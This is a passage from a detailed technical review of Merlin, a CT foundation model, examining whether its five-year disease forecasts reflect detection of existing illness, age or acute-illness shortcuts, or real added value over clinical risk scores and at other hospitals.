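To calculate AUROCs, Pickhardt and colleagues kept only people who had either an event or the full period of follow-up. Merlin's labels use the same unequal rule. It seems to have done little harm in this study, since aortic calcium scored 0.743 under the rule and 0.735 in Cox models, which can use short records. The problem is probably smaller here than for Merlin because the people were healthy and the rule excluded only about a quarter of them, whereas for Merlin it excluded a large part of a much sicker group.

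One participant, a 57-year-old man with no symptoms, had a low risk according to a standard clinical score. His scan showed an aortic calcium score of 5,070, a liver density of 28 HU, and three times as much visceral as subcutaneous fat. A model based on these three measurements put his five-year risk of a cardiovascular event at 40%. He had a heart attack three years after the scan. Pickhardt and colleagues chose his case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such warnings are right.

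These results support the idea behind Merlin's forecast for heart and artery disease, since the median time to a cardiovascular event was 4.4 years. They do not cover new diagnoses of diabetes, kidney disease or osteoporosis. The scans also differ from Merlin's because they used no dye, came from one manufacturer's scanners, and showed people well enough to attend a screening appointment.

### Diabetes in Korean health checks

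For diabetes, the most relevant study followed 32,166 adults in Korea who had combined PET and CT scans as part of a health check. According to *Routine CT Screening Can Identify Diabetes Risk* (2024), a release from the Radiological Society of North America, 6% had diabetes at the start, and another 9% developed it over a median of 7.3 years. Software measured fat, muscle, liver density and aortic calcium from the scans. The visceral fat index was the best single predictor of both existing and future diabetes.

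Visceral fat predicted diabetes much better in women than in men. AuntMinnie's *CT imaging markers flag diabetes cardiometabolic disease risk* gives AUROCs of 0.82 in women and 0.70 in men. For later diabetes, the C-index, a version of the AUROC for people followed over different lengths of time, was 0.82 in women and 0.68 in men. Adding muscle area, liver fat and aortic calcium raised the C-index by only 0.01 in each sex, to 0.83 and 0.69.

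In a study that separated out people who had diabetes at the start, visceral fat ranked future cases almost as well as existing ones. This is good evidence that a CT scan can forecast diabetes, but it also means that doctors can't tell from a high visceral fat score whether a patient already has the disease or may develop it later.

MRI studies also link visceral fat to future diabetes. In the UK Biobank, a large health study of British volunteers, people whose visceral fat was more than one standard deviation above average had 2.26 times the risk faced by people in the middle of the range, according to RSNA's *AI Model Analyses Body Composition to Predict Health Risks* (2026).

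### Two studies from late 2026

At RSNA's 2026 annual meeting, a Stanford team presented measurements of the amount and density of abdominal fat in 23,020 patients with a mean age of 55. Lenta.ru's *Найден скрытый признак развития заболеваний сердца и почек* (2026) reports that patients in the early stages of metabolic illness, such as obesity and prediabetes, had too much fat, while patients with heart or kidney failure had noticeably less. Салахова (2026), in *Ученые нашли связь между состоянием жира на животе и болезнями сердца*, adds that the remaining fat was denser and had features associated with inflammation.

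If this is right, a rule that more fat means more risk would miss some of the sickest patients. A network that reads the whole scan could learn both patterns, which might give it an advantage over a single measurement of fat volume. But RSNA's *AI Tool Measures Fat on CT to Spot Common Deadly Disorder* (2026) describes the findings as associations with "clinically defined stages" of illness that patients had already reached, so they do not show that dense fat comes before the illness. Fluid retention, which is common in heart and kidney failure, can also make fat look denser.

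In the other study, Ayis Pyrros, a radiologist in Illinois, and his colleagues examined how much a computer can infer from the shape of the abdomen alone. They traced the skin in 23,479 abdominal CT scans, calculated 165 shape measurements, such as width, depth and circumference, and trained a network to use them to predict tissue measurements and diseases. The network received no image of the organs and no information about age or sex. The team then tested it on 24,913 scans from Merlin's public dataset, according to Healthcare in Europe's *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape* (2026).

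*Can AI-Enabled Volumetric Tissue Segmentation Be an Alternative to CT Biomarkers* (Hall, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.951 for visceral obesity, 0.836 for osteoporosis, 0.799 for heart failure and 0.72 for type 2 diabetes. Merlin's forecasts scored similarly, with 0.80 for osteoporosis and 0.72 for diabetes. The comparison is loose, because neither Hall nor Healthcare in Europe explains whether the patients already had these diseases when they were scanned or developed them later. Still, it strengthens the suspicion that Merlin's diabetes forecast depends mostly on body fat, which would explain why networks without medical pretraining did just as well.

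The high AUROC for osteoporosis is more surprising, because Pyrros said that bone density and arterial calcium were harder to predict from the outside of the body, and that age predicts them better. Perhaps the body's outline shows who is likely to have the disease, such as a thin older woman, without showing anything about her bones. Merlin's input includes the same outline, so its good score for osteoporosis does not prove that it uses the vertebrae.

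### New disease or undiagnosed disease?

In Merlin's labels, a disease starts at its first diagnosis code. A correct forecast may therefore mean that Merlin predicted a new disease or detected one the patient already had. How often each happens probably varies by disease.

For diabetes, Merlin is probably both detecting existing disease and predicting new cases. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) estimated that 38.4 million Americans had diabetes in 2021 and that 8.7 million of them, nearly a quarter, were undiagnosed. Doctors diagnosed about 1.2 million adults that year. At that rate, they would diagnose six million over five years, fewer than the number who were already undiagnosed at the start. In principle, a model could therefore score well on five-year diagnoses by recognising only people who already have the disease. The Korean results are the best reason to think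 that Merlin does more than this, because visceral fat could also be used to rank diabetes risk among people who did not have the disease at the start.

For chronic kidney disease, detection seems the more likely explanation. The CDC estimates that as many as nine in ten adults with the disease do not know they have it, which would be about 32 million of the 36 million cases cited earlier. Some of them may still have a diagnosis code, since a doctor can record mild kidney disease without the patient remembering it. Kidney function usually declines slowly, and the changes in size and outline that a CT scan can show tend to come late. If Merlin relies on how the kidneys look, it is probably finding patients whose disease is well advanced.

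The case for detection is strongest for osteoporosis, which doctors usually diagnose when bone density is at least 2.5 standard deviations below the average for young adults. One standard deviation is roughly a tenth of a young adult's bone density, so a woman who loses 1% of her bone a year would fall by only about half a standard deviation in five years. Almost anyone who develops osteoporosis within five years of a scan is therefore already close to the threshold when scanned. Many others already have the disease by then, and most people with it appear to be undiagnosed. A national survey that measured bone density in 2017–2018 found osteoporosis in about one in eight Americans aged 50 and over.

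High blood pressure is harder to judge because an abdominal scan can show its causes and effects but not the pressure itself. In a US survey from 2021 to 2023, about 59% of adults with hypertension, counting anyone at or above 130/80, knew they had it. RSNA's *Hidden Muscle Fat Poses Danger to Heart, Metabolism* (2026) describes an MRI study of 11,348 people with no known illnesses and a median age of 43. Those with more fat between their muscles were more likely to already have high blood pressure and unhealthy blood sugar. A model that learned this pattern from scans and later diagnoses would seem to predict future disease when it was detecting conditions patients already had.

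CT biomarkers can identify people with metabolic syndrome, a combination of conditions such as a large waist, high blood pressure and high blood sugar. AuntMinnie's *AI can opportunistically screen for metabolic syndrome* describes 7,785 patients, 738 of whom had the syndrome. Every CT measurement differed between patients with the syndrome and those without it.

Heart and artery disease falls somewhere in between. Plaque takes decades to build up, so most people who have a heart attack within five years of a scan already have plaque when they are scanned. The heart attack itself is still in the future, and doctors can sometimes prevent it. But a first diagnosis code for ischemic heart disease may instead record narrowed arteries that a doctor found during a test in someone who hasn't had a heart attack.

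The scan itself may have led to some of the diagnoses. ICD-10 has a code for atherosclerosis of the aorta, I70.0. If the Stanford team's list of codes for atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease included it, a radiologist could mention calcium in the report, a doctor could enter the code a week later, and the patient would count as having developed the disease. A radiologist who notices a collapsed vertebra may also prompt a bone density test and a diagnosis of osteoporosis. Merlin learned from radiology reports to recognise what radiologists write about, so it would probably be good at "forecasting" these diagnoses. Repeating the analysis without patients whose reports mention the relevant sign would show how much these cases contribute to Merlin's measured accuracy.

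The distinction is not always sharp, because the diagnosis of most of these diseases depends on a cutoff in a measurement that changes gradually. A man whose blood sugar is just below the cutoff for diabetes does not yet have the disease, but his body is almost the same as that of a man just above it.

### Why the difference matters

Finding an undiagnosed disease and predicting a new one are both valuable, but they call for different follow-up. A patient who already has the disease can start treatment at once, while one who is likely to develop it may have time to prevent it.

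Suppose Merlin gives a woman a high score for diabetes. Her doctor can order an HbA1c test, which measures average blood sugar over the past two or three months. A result of 6.5% or more usually means diabetes, and she can start treatment once a second test confirms it. A result between 5.7% and 6.4% means prediabetes, for which weight loss and exercise can delay or prevent the disease. A result of 5.3% is normal. If Merlin only detects existing diabetes, she can then disregard the score. If it predicts future diabetes, she still has a raised risk and should repeat the test in a year or so.

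The number of tests the hospital needs to run depends on whether the flagged patients already have the disease. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients with 150 future diagnoses, Merlin flagged 254 people, 84 of them correctly. If all 84 already had the disease, one round of 254 blood tests could find them. If none had it yet, the first round would find nobody, and testing all 254 people once a year for five years would take up to 1,270 tests.

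Prevention also requires different evidence from finding undiagnosed disease, and the average AUROC of 0.757 provides neither kind. To use Merlin to find undiagnosed kidney disease, a hospital has to show that flagged patients have abnormal blood or urine tests now. If the goal is prevention, it has to show that among patients with normal tests, those with high scores develop kidney disease more often than those with low scores.

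### How to separate them

The most reliable check is to test patients for the disease at the time of the scan. The table lists a suitable test for each disease and the main difficulty with using it for hospital patients.

| Disease | Test at the time of the scan | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chronic kidney disease | Creatinine in the blood and protein in the urine | Acute illness can change both, so doctors repeat them after three months |
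| Diabetes | HbA1c | Blood loss or a transfusion can distort it |
| Hypertension | Several blood pressure readings, preferably at home | Pain and anxiety raise blood pressure |
| Osteoporosis | Bone density scan | Few hospital patients have one |
| Ischemic heart disease | CT of the coronary arteries | It shows plaque, but not whether a heart attack will follow |
| Atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease | CT or ultrasound of the arteries | Many older people have some plaque |

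The Stanford team could do part of this with existing records. Hospitals often measure creatinine before injecting contrast dye, because the dye can be risky for people with poor kidney function. Nearly all of Merlin's scans used dye, so many of the patients probably have a creatinine result from about the same time. The team could remove patients with abnormal results and recalculate the AUROC for kidney disease. For bone density, the scan can serve as the test. RSNA's *AI Succeeds at Opportunistic Screening for Osteoporosis* (2026) describes software that identifies low bone density in CT scans taken for other reasons. If Merlin could still rank patients with normal vertebral measurements by risk, it would be detecting more than low bone density.

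Leaving out diagnoses made in the first year is easier but would not remove all the undiagnosed cases. Suppose people with undiagnosed diabetes wait four years on average for a diagnosis, at a constant rate. The share diagnosed by year t is then

$$1-e^{-t/4}$$

This gives 22% after one year and 71% after five. Excluding the first year would remove 22 of every 71 such patients from the positive examples, leaving more than two thirds. So even if the AUROC barely fell, that would not prove that Merlin predicts new disease.

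### Features "lost to human eyes"

NIH's announcement raised the possibility that Merlin detects features "lost to human eyes". This is probably true in a modest sense, because some CT biomarkers differ between patients by amounts that software can measure but nobody could judge reliably by eye. In the bowel cancer screening group, median vertebral density was 146 HU in people who died and 169 HU in those who survived. Radiologists often view the abdomen with a display range of 400 HU from black to white, so that 23 HU difference is about 6% of the range. The difference in liver density was 2 HU, or 0.5% of the range.

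Merlin could also use signs that radiologists see but leave out of their reports, such as a little calcium in the aorta of a 70-year-old with appendicitis.

Nothing in the study supports a stronger reading of NIH's statement, that Merlin has found signs of future disease that medicine does not yet know about. To test this, researchers could measure calcium, fat, muscle, liver and bone in the same scans, combine the measurements in a simple model, and check whether adding Merlin's score improves the predictions. If it did, they would have a reason to look for unknown signs.

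Blankemeier and colleagues used one method, counterfactual images, to examine how the model makes its predictions. Software alters a real scan until the model's prediction changes, and researchers then compare the two versions. If the model is recognising an enlarged spleen, the spleen should shrink in the altered image as the model's score for that finding falls, and the other organs should stay much the same.

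The counterfactual images in the study covered pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) and an enlarged spleen. Radiologists can easily see both, so the images can confirm that Merlin responds to the right part of the body but cannot reveal features that radiologists don't see. They also provide little evidence about how Merlin makes its five-year forecast, because fine-tuning added new outputs and may have changed which features the network uses.

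Counterfactual images could also be used to test the forecast. Lowering a patient's osteoporosis score should brighten the vertebrae in the altered image. If the skin outline changed instead, the model would be relying on body shape. However, the software can only draw changes it has learned to draw, and several features may change together. A cruder test would be to blank out the spine, the aorta or the kidneys and measure how far the AUROC falls.

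### Possible shortcuts

A network sometimes learns a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in its training data but has little to do with the disease. Shortcuts are hard to notice when the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, because the shortcuts work for them too.

Blankemeier and colleagues checked whether Merlin relied on the length of the text instead of its meaning when it matched scans with the findings sections of reports. They did this by also testing it on impressions, the short summaries that it had not seen in training. They describe no similar check for its predictions of chronic disease.

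The use of contrast dye could be a clue to a diagnosis, especially kidney disease. Doctors are more likely to leave out the dye when a patient's kidneys work poorly, so a scan without it hints at a kidney problem. But only 0.26% of the scans in the dataset had no dye. At that rate, about three of the roughly 1,005 scans with usable labels for kidney disease would lack it, too few to matter. Delayed scans, which doctors often order to examine the urinary tract, made up 2.4% of the dataset, which would be about 24 of the 1,005. The brightness of the dye is a subtler clue. It depends partly on the patient's weight and how well the heart pumps, so it reflects some real medical information as well as differences in how the hospital gave the injection.

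Signs of acute illness are a more serious concern, because most of the scans came from inpatients or emergency patients. Very ill patients may have drains, feeding tubes or fluid in the abdomen. They may also be unable to raise their arms above their heads, as is usual for this scan, and arms beside the body cause streaks across the image. These signs aren't specific to diabetes or osteoporosis, but a network could still score better by recognising very ill patients, because detection bias and unequal follow-up both make them more likely to count as progressors.

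A simple example shows how much. Suppose 60% of the patients who later receive a diagnosis were inpatients, compared with 35% of those who stay healthy. A model that recognised inpatients and nothing else would have an AUROC of

$$\frac{1+0.60-0.35}{2}=0.625$$

That is halfway between guessing and 0.75, without any information about the disease. The real percentages are unknown outside the team, which could calculate Merlin's AUROC separately for inpatients, emergency patients and outpatients. If the score stayed about as high within each group, this shortcut could not explain much of it.

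As a negative control, researchers could also fine-tune Merlin to predict something an abdominal scan should not show, such as a first diagnosis of impacted earwax. If Merlin did well at ranking patients of the same age by their risk of this diagnosis, it would have to be detecting which patients see doctors often, and the same ability would be inflating its scores for the six diseases.

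## Does the scan add to what a doctor already knows?

Blankemeier and colleagues compared Merlin's five-year forecasts only with those of other image networks, not with forecasts based on age and sex, blood tests, or the risk scores that doctors already use. The average AUROC of 0.757 therefore measures how well Merlin ranks patients from a scan alone, not how much the scan adds to what a doctor already knows.

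### What age alone could explain

All six diseases become more common with age, and a network can estimate age from a scan. In *Demographic Predictability in 3D CT Foundation Embeddings* (2024), a simple linear model estimated patients' ages from the embeddings of CT Foundation, a Google model that Merlin outperformed on other tasks. The typical error was 3.8 years. A similar model identified the patients' sex with an AUROC of 0.998. *Targeted Deep Regression* (2026) reports an average error of about 2.8 years for age estimates from whole-body MRI scans of about 31,000 people. Ages in Merlin's dataset have a standard deviation of almost 20 years, so an error of 3.8 years would leave about 4% of the variation in age unexplained.

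How much of Merlin's AUROC could come from age depends on how much older the progressors were than the patients who stayed healthy. If ages in both groups follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, and the averages differ by Δ years, then ranking patients by age alone gives

$$A_{\text{age}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

With a standard deviation of 19 years in age, age alone would give an AUROC of 0.65 if patients who develop a disease are on average 10 years older than those who don't. If they are 19 years older, it would give 0.76, the same as Merlin's average. The published mean age of 54 is for the whole dataset, not for each group, so the real gap is unknown and could be outside this range.

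Merlin's lead over the ImageNet baseline doesn't show that the scan adds to what a doctor already knows. Both networks can estimate age from the scan, and part of the lead could come from Merlin estimating it better. A doctor can read the patient's exact age in the record, so any accuracy that comes from age doesn't help them.

The Stanford team could use its existing data to check whether Merlin predicts disease better than age and sex alone. It could train a model on only the age and sex of the same training patients, then test it on the same test patients. It could also recalculate Merlin's AUROC using only pairs of patients of the same sex and within two years of age. If the result were close to 0.5, Merlin would be doing little more than estimating age and sex. If it stayed near 0.75, age would explain very little of Merlin's performance.

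### The scores doctors already use

Doctors have well-established scores for several of these diseases. The table lists one each for cardiovascular disease, fractures, diabetes and kidney disease, and all four scores use age as an input.

| Score | What it predicts | What the doctor enters |
|---|---|---|
| PREVENT (American Heart Association) | Cardiovascular disease over 10 or 30 years | Age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, body mass index (BMI), kidney function, diabetes, smoking, medication |
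| FRAX | A hip or other major fracture over 10 years | Age, sex, height, weight, earlier fractures, a parent's hip fracture, smoking, alcohol, steroids, some illnesses; bone density if known |
| Cambridge Diabetes Risk Score | Type 2 diabetes | Age, sex, BMI, smoking, family history, blood pressure tablets, steroids |
| CKD Prognosis Consortium equations | Reduced kidney function over 5 years | Age, sex, ethnicity, kidney function, protein in the urine, BMI, smoking, high blood pressure, heart disease; more for people with diabetes |

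FRAX predicts broken bones, while Merlin predicts a first diagnosis code for osteoporosis. The Osteoporosis Self-assessment Tool is a closer comparison. It subtracts a person's age in years from their weight in kilograms and divides by five. A 75-year-old woman who weighs 55 kg scores −4, and lower scores mean a higher risk. A hospital has no reason to use Merlin for osteoporosis if it can't predict the diagnosis more accurately than this formula.

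The published accuracy of these scores is often as high as Merlin's. *Prognostic value of PREVENT, PCE, and social determinants of health* found an AUROC of 0.77 for PREVENT in predicting cardiovascular death over ten years, compared with 0.71 for the older pooled cohort equations (PCE). Of its 1,998 participants, 55 died of cardiovascular disease. The Cambridge score reached 0.765 in a recent British study. The kidney equations, published in 2019, typically scored about 0.85 in people without diabetes and 0.80 in people with it. FRAX tends to be less accurate, often scoring between 0.6 and 0.75 when bone density is unknown.

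But we can't rank Merlin against these scores without testing them on the same patients, because an AUROC depends on the patients as well as the model. In the PREVENT study, leaving out everyone under 40 lowered PREVENT's AUROC from 0.77 to 0.73 and the PCE's from 0.71 to 0.67, although neither score had changed. Young people rarely die of heart disease, so a score that includes age easily ranks them below the rest. Merlin's patients vary in age much more than the volunteers in most cohort studies, which makes them easier to rank by age. They were also much sicker, and their outcomes came from hospital codes.

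### The 2023 heart disease study

The closest thing to such a comparison is an earlier Stanford project. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues used 8,139 abdominal CT scans of emergency patients (mean age 52) who had abdominal pain and no earlier diagnosis of ischemic heart disease. A first diagnosis followed 355 of the scans (4.4%) within a year. For the five-year forecast, the team had 1,747 usable scans, and a diagnosis followed 440 of them (25.2%). This share overstates the real five-year risk because the team selected patients by the same kind of unequal follow-up rule as in Merlin's study.

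The team trained several models on 80% of the scans and tested them on the rest:

- The image model was a network that read a single slice, at the level of the third lumbar vertebra.
- The records model used 422 facts from the year before the scan, including age, sex, blood pressure, laboratory results, diagnoses, procedures and medication.
- The combined model took the risks from both and weighted them.
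- A simpler model used only two measurements from the slice, muscle density and the ratio of visceral to subcutaneous fat.

The comparison scores were the Framingham risk score, which predicts ischemic heart disease from factors such as age, sex and cholesterol, and the PCE, which also cover stroke. The table gives AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals. The last column is the area under the precision-recall curve at five years, where random guessing would give about 0.25.

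| Model | AUROC, one year | AUROC, five years | Precision-recall, five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framingham | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) | 0.71 (0.65–0.77) | 0.43 |
| PCE | 0.77 (0.71–0.81) | 0.73 (0.68–0.79) | 0.44 |
| Two measurements | 0.70 (0.65–0.76) | 0.68 (0.62–0.75) | 0.36 |
| PCE and two measurements | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 0.72 (0.66–0.78) | 0.41 |
| Image only | 0.76 (0.70–0.81) | 0.78 (0.71–0.83) | 0.56 |
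| Records only | 0.80 (0.75–0.84) | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 0.51 |
| Image and records | 0.81 (0.76–0.85) | 0.80 (0.74–0.85) | 0.60 |

Predictions from the image and records together were better than the PCE's at one year (P = 0.02) and five years (P = 0.03). Predictions from the image alone were not clearly better than the PCE's on AUROC at either point, but were slightly better on the precision-recall measure at five years (P = 0.048). Adding the two tissue measurements to the PCE did not improve its predictions.

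These comparisons put the older scores at a disadvantage. Both were designed to predict risk over ten years, and many patients had no recent cholesterol result, so the team filled the gaps with the median value. If two patients had the same filled-in values, their scores could differ only because of the remaining factors, such as age and sex.

For a doctor who has the patient's records, the scan's contribution is the combined model's gain in AUROC over records alone, which was 0.01 at one year and 0.04 at five years. The paper gives P values for several other pairs of models, but not for this one. The five-year test set had about 349 scans, with 88 later diagnoses. By the Hanley–McNeil formula, the margin of error on the five-year gain would be between ±0.04 and ±0.06, depending on how similarly the two models ranked patients. The scan may have added something at five years, but the test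 set was too small to be sure.

The estimates also changed between versions of the study. *Use of Multi-Modal Data and Machine Learning to Improve Cardiovascular Disease Care* (Amal, Safarnejad and colleagues, 2022) describes an earlier version with only 15 more five-year scans. There, the five-year AUROC was 0.84 for records, 0.81 for the image and 0.86 for both. Adding the image to the records raised the AUROC by only 0.02. Records also did better than the image, whereas in the published paper they did slightly worse.

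Age had the most influence on the records model. In the one-year version, the ten most important features also included how often the patient's blood sugar had been measured, which could be a sign of detection bias.

Merlin scored 0.76 for heart disease using the whole scan, while the older image model scored 0.78 at the same hospital using one slice. The patients and labels differed, and the older model was trained on roughly 350 positive cases, compared with Merlin's 69. Still, these results give no sign that using the whole scan predicts heart disease better than using one slice.

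According to Stanford Medicine's *Opportunistic CT*, the group's approach to screening for chronic disorders combines automated scan measurements with the patient's health record. The Merlin forecast does not combine the two.

### How to test for added value

The usual method is to fit two models to the same patients, one with the known risk factors and one that also includes the scan. With s as the score from the scan and p as the patient's risk, the second model might be

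$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\beta_1\,\text{age}+\beta_2\,\text{sex}+\dots+\gamma s$$

The first model omits γs but is otherwise the same. Researchers then test both models on patients neither was trained on, and compare how well they rank patients, how well calibrated they are, and which patients they classify differently.

A high AUROC for the scan alone doesn't guarantee a gain. Suppose the scan and a clinical score each have an AUROC of 0.757, so that each separates future cases from other patients by d = 0.985 standard deviations. If the two are correlated by ρ within each group, and all the scores follow bell curves, the best combination has an AUROC of

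$$A_{\text{both}}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{1+\rho}}\right)$$

Combining the scan score with a clinical score raises the AUROC to 0.84 if the two are uncorrelated, to 0.79 if their correlation is 0.5, and to only 0.77 if it is 0.8. A scan score that mostly reflects age and body fat would be closely correlated with clinical scores that include age and BMI, so the gain could be small.

The most common measure of reclassification is the net reclassification improvement (NRI):

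$$\mathrm{NRI}=\big[P(\text{up}\mid\text{case})-P(\text{down}\mid\text{case})\big]+\big[P(\text{down}\mid\text{other})-P(\text{up}\mid\text{other})\big]$$

"Up" means that the new model puts a patient in a higher risk group than the old one did. Suppose a hospital flags patients whose risk is above 10%. Among 150 patients who later develop the disease, adding the scan moves 15 above the threshold and 6 below it. Among the 850 who don't, it moves 40 above and 60 below. The NRI is 9/150 + 20/850, or 8.4%. The counts are more informative than the NRI because they show that the hospital would find nine more cases and raise 20 fewer false alarms.

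The continuous NRI has no threshold, so it counts every rise or fall in predicted risk, however small. Its maximum is 200%, so a large percentage can describe a modest improvement. *Computed tomography and coronary artery calcium score for screening*, a review of heart scans, cautions that the NRI is not the best way to measure what a new marker adds.

Some researchers also estimate how many illnesses a better model would prevent. *Combined clinical, metabolomic, and polygenic scores for cardiovascular risk prediction* estimates that screening 100,000 people in the UK with SCORE2, a European risk score, would prevent 208 cases of cardiovascular disease, and that adding 11 blood measurements would raise that to 317. The benefit of adding a scan score would have to be compared with gains like this one.

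### A full test with MRI

The best example of a full test for abdominal imaging used MRI. In *Abdominal MRI‐Derived Liver, Visceral Fat, and Pancreatic Phenotypes Improve Prediction*, Peng, Diao and colleagues (2026) followed 36,833 UK Biobank volunteers for a median of 7.4 years. They excluded everyone with known type 2 diabetes or an HbA1c result in the diabetic range, and 570 of the remaining people later developed the disease. The team built its models on 70% of the volunteers and tested them on the other 30%, who included 171 of the new cases. The MRI measurements were liver fat, liver volume, visceral fat and pancreas volume.

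| Model | C-index in the test group |
|---|---|
| Cambridge score | 0.765 |
| MRI only | 0.792 |
| Cambridge score and HbA1c | 0.820 |
| Cambridge score, HbA1c and MRI | 0.849 |

MRI alone did slightly better than the Cambridge score, which needs no blood test, but worse than the Cambridge score combined with HbA1c. Adding MRI to that combination raised the C-index by 0.029 (0.018 to 0.041), about half the 0.055 gained by adding HbA1c to the Cambridge score. Adding tape-measured waist circumference instead of MRI raised it by 0.011.

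Adding MRI hardly changed calibration. Over seven years, 1.52% of the test group developed diabetes, and the average predicted risk was 1.49% without MRI and 1.48% with it. The continuous NRI was 56.2%, which looks large next to a C-index gain of 0.029.

MRI also raised the C-index by 0.045 among people whose HbA1c was below 39 mmol/mol, well within the normal range. This is a small subgroup analysis, but it suggests that abdominal images can help predict new diabetes as well as find cases doctors have missed. Merlin might not match these results, because MRI measures liver fat more reliably than a CT scan with contrast dye.

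Peng and colleagues could measure such a small gain because both models ranked the same people and the test group had 171 new cases. Merlin's test set probably has 23 to 45 new cases per disease. With 30 cases and everything else equal, the margin of error on the gain would grow from about ±0.012 to ±0.03. The Stanford team could reduce this margin by cross-validation, which rotates the test set so that every usable scan is tested once.

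### Tests with CT

There is less evidence for abdominal CT. Besides the 2023 Stanford study, there is one by Pickhardt and colleagues of people screened for bowel cancer. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues cite its finding that adding CT measurements to the Framingham score raised the AUROC for cardiovascular events within two years from 0.71 to 0.77. They also describe a study of outpatients by Magudia and colleagues, in which visceral fat area was the only muscle or fat measurement still associated with later heart attacks after adjusting for BMI and other risk factors.

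*Association of pre-transplant CT-derived perirenal fat measurements with post-transplant diabetes mellitus* tested whether CT measurements of fat help predict diabetes after a kidney transplant. A model with age, sex and BMI had an AUROC of 0.632. Adding the thickness of fat in front of the right kidney raised it to 0.720, and adding the thickness of fat under the skin at the front of the body instead raised it to 0.689. The confidence intervals are wide, and the starting model did not include blood sugar. Drugs given after a transplant can cause diabetes, so these gains may not apply to other patients.

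The evidence is stronger for scans of the chest and heart, and most of it concerns calcium in the coronary arteries. In one study cited by the review of heart scans, adding coronary calcium to SCORE2 raised its C-index for cardiovascular events from 0.61 to 0.75. *Coronary artery calcium score*, another review, notes that an abdominal CT normally includes the lower part of the heart, so Merlin's scans may show some of this calcium.

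Once doctors know the coronary calcium score, further gains in prediction tend to be smaller. *Beyond Coronary Stenosis* describes a Swedish study of 24,791 people, where detailed CT images of the coronary arteries improved prediction only modestly beyond risk factors and calcium. According to HospiMedica's *AI Analysis of Pericardial Fat Refines Long-Term Heart Disease Risk*, measuring the volume of fat around the heart improved prediction beyond the PREVENT risk score and coronary calcium in nearly 12,000 adults, mainly in those at low risk by the standard scores.

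*Aortic and Cardiac Structure From Routine CT Predict Cardiovascular Risk Beyond PREVENT* (2026) is a good model for the study Merlin needs. The team developed its score on 13,437 lung cancer screening scans, then compared it with PREVENT and coronary calcium in patients who had routine chest scans at a different institution. A study of Merlin could do the same with abdominal scans.

### Patients whose risk factors nobody recorded

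Supporters of opportunistic screening can reply that many patients don't have a risk score. PREVENT needs cholesterol and blood pressure, and someone who sees a doctor only in emergencies may have no recent results. Zambrano Chaves and colleagues found that a considerable proportion of their patients lacked the laboratory results needed for the Framingham score or the PCE. They suggest using the scan to alert the doctor to patients at particularly high risk.

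This is a reasonable use, and it doesn't require the scan to beat a complete clinical score. But the hospital knows these patients' age and sex, and often their weight and current medication, and could use those to decide whom to contact first. Merlin would be useful only if its predictions were a better guide to that decision than this basic information.

The missing information is also easy to collect. Suppose a 58-year-old man who has not seen a doctor in ten years has a CT scan for suspected appendicitis. A nurse will measure his blood pressure anyway, and the laboratory can test the blood he has already given for cholesterol and HbA1c. His doctor can use those results to calculate a PREVENT score, and the scan is then useful only for what it adds to that score. The scan's main contribution would be to prompt the tests, and a rule to test everyone over 40 without recent results might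 do that just as well.

We know least about Merlin's accuracy in patients who rarely see a doctor. The labelling rule excludes many of them, and some of those labelled healthy may have undiagnosed disease. Before relying on Merlin for these patients, a hospital would need to test a sample of them, including some with low scores.

A second argument is that clinical scores can miss disease that a scan shows. *PREVENT vs PCE thresholds for coronary artery calcium referral* examined Brazilian adults who had a coronary calcium score of 100 or more, a sign of substantial plaque. PREVENT put 51.4% of them below a 5% risk. But it still distinguished well between people with and without this much calcium, with an AUROC of 0.80. Lowering the threshold would therefore have caught more of those with it without a scan, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

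## Does the forecast hold up at other hospitals and against other models?

Blankemeier and colleagues tested Merlin's five-year forecast only on Stanford patients. They used the 44,098 scans from other hospitals to test whether Merlin recognises conditions that are already visible. Other groups have since run the released model on liver tumours, lung cancer and infections, but not on the six chronic diseases.

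### Recognising findings at other hospitals

The outside scans included 37,855 abdominal scans from three hospitals. Merlin classified each of 30 findings as present or absent by comparing the scan with short descriptions of both possibilities. The team did not fine-tune Merlin for this test. At the first outside hospital, in another state, the average F1 score was 0.647 (95% confidence interval 0.607 to 0.678), compared with 0.741 at Stanford.

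The F1 score combines positive predictive value and sensitivity:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

TP is the number of correct flags, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of missed cases. Suppose 50 of 100 scans show fluid in the abdomen, and a model flags 50 scans. If 37 of the flags are correct, there are 13 false alarms and 13 missed cases, and F1 is 74/100, or 0.74. If only 32 are correct, F1 falls to 0.64, a drop about as large as the one at the outside hospital.

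Merlin's F1 score of 0.647 is hard to judge because F1 doesn't count scans correctly left unflagged. The team chose its examples so that half of them had the finding in question. With that balance, flipping a coin would score 0.5 and flagging every scan would score 0.67. If the outside examples had the same balance, Merlin did slightly worse than a program that flags everything. Merlin didn't get its score by flagging everything, so it had still learned something, but an AUROC would have shown more clearly how well it separated scans with the finding from those without it.

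Other models did worse than Merlin at this hospital. For networks that read a scan slice by slice and then combine the results, F1 fell by about a quarter, twice as much as Merlin's, to below chance. Merlin also beat the next-best model at the other two hospitals, by 16% and 9%.

The hospitals differed from Stanford in several ways:

| | Stanford test set | Out of state | In state, mostly Canon scanners | In state, mostly GE scanners |
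|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal scans | 5,137 | 6,997 | 25,986 | 4,872 |
| Mean age | 54.5 | 62.3 | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Slices thicker than 3 mm | under 0.1% | 98% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| Main scanner makers | GE 61%, Siemens 39% | GE 99.6% | Canon 96% | GE 92% |
| Scans at 100 kilovolts | 38% | 9% | 3% | 1.5% |

Blankemeier and colleagues partly blame thick CT slices, which blur small details, for the out-of-state result. Merlin still did well there on large, obvious findings, such as fluid around the lungs, an enlarged spleen or a missing gallbladder. It did worse on subtle ones, such as appendicitis, swollen lymph nodes and free air in the abdomen.

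The other explanation is the wording of the reports. Stanford radiologists describe normal organs with a standard template, while those at the out-of-state hospital use their own words. The team labeled the scans by searching the reports for set phrases, so some of the apparent errors could come from wrong labels.

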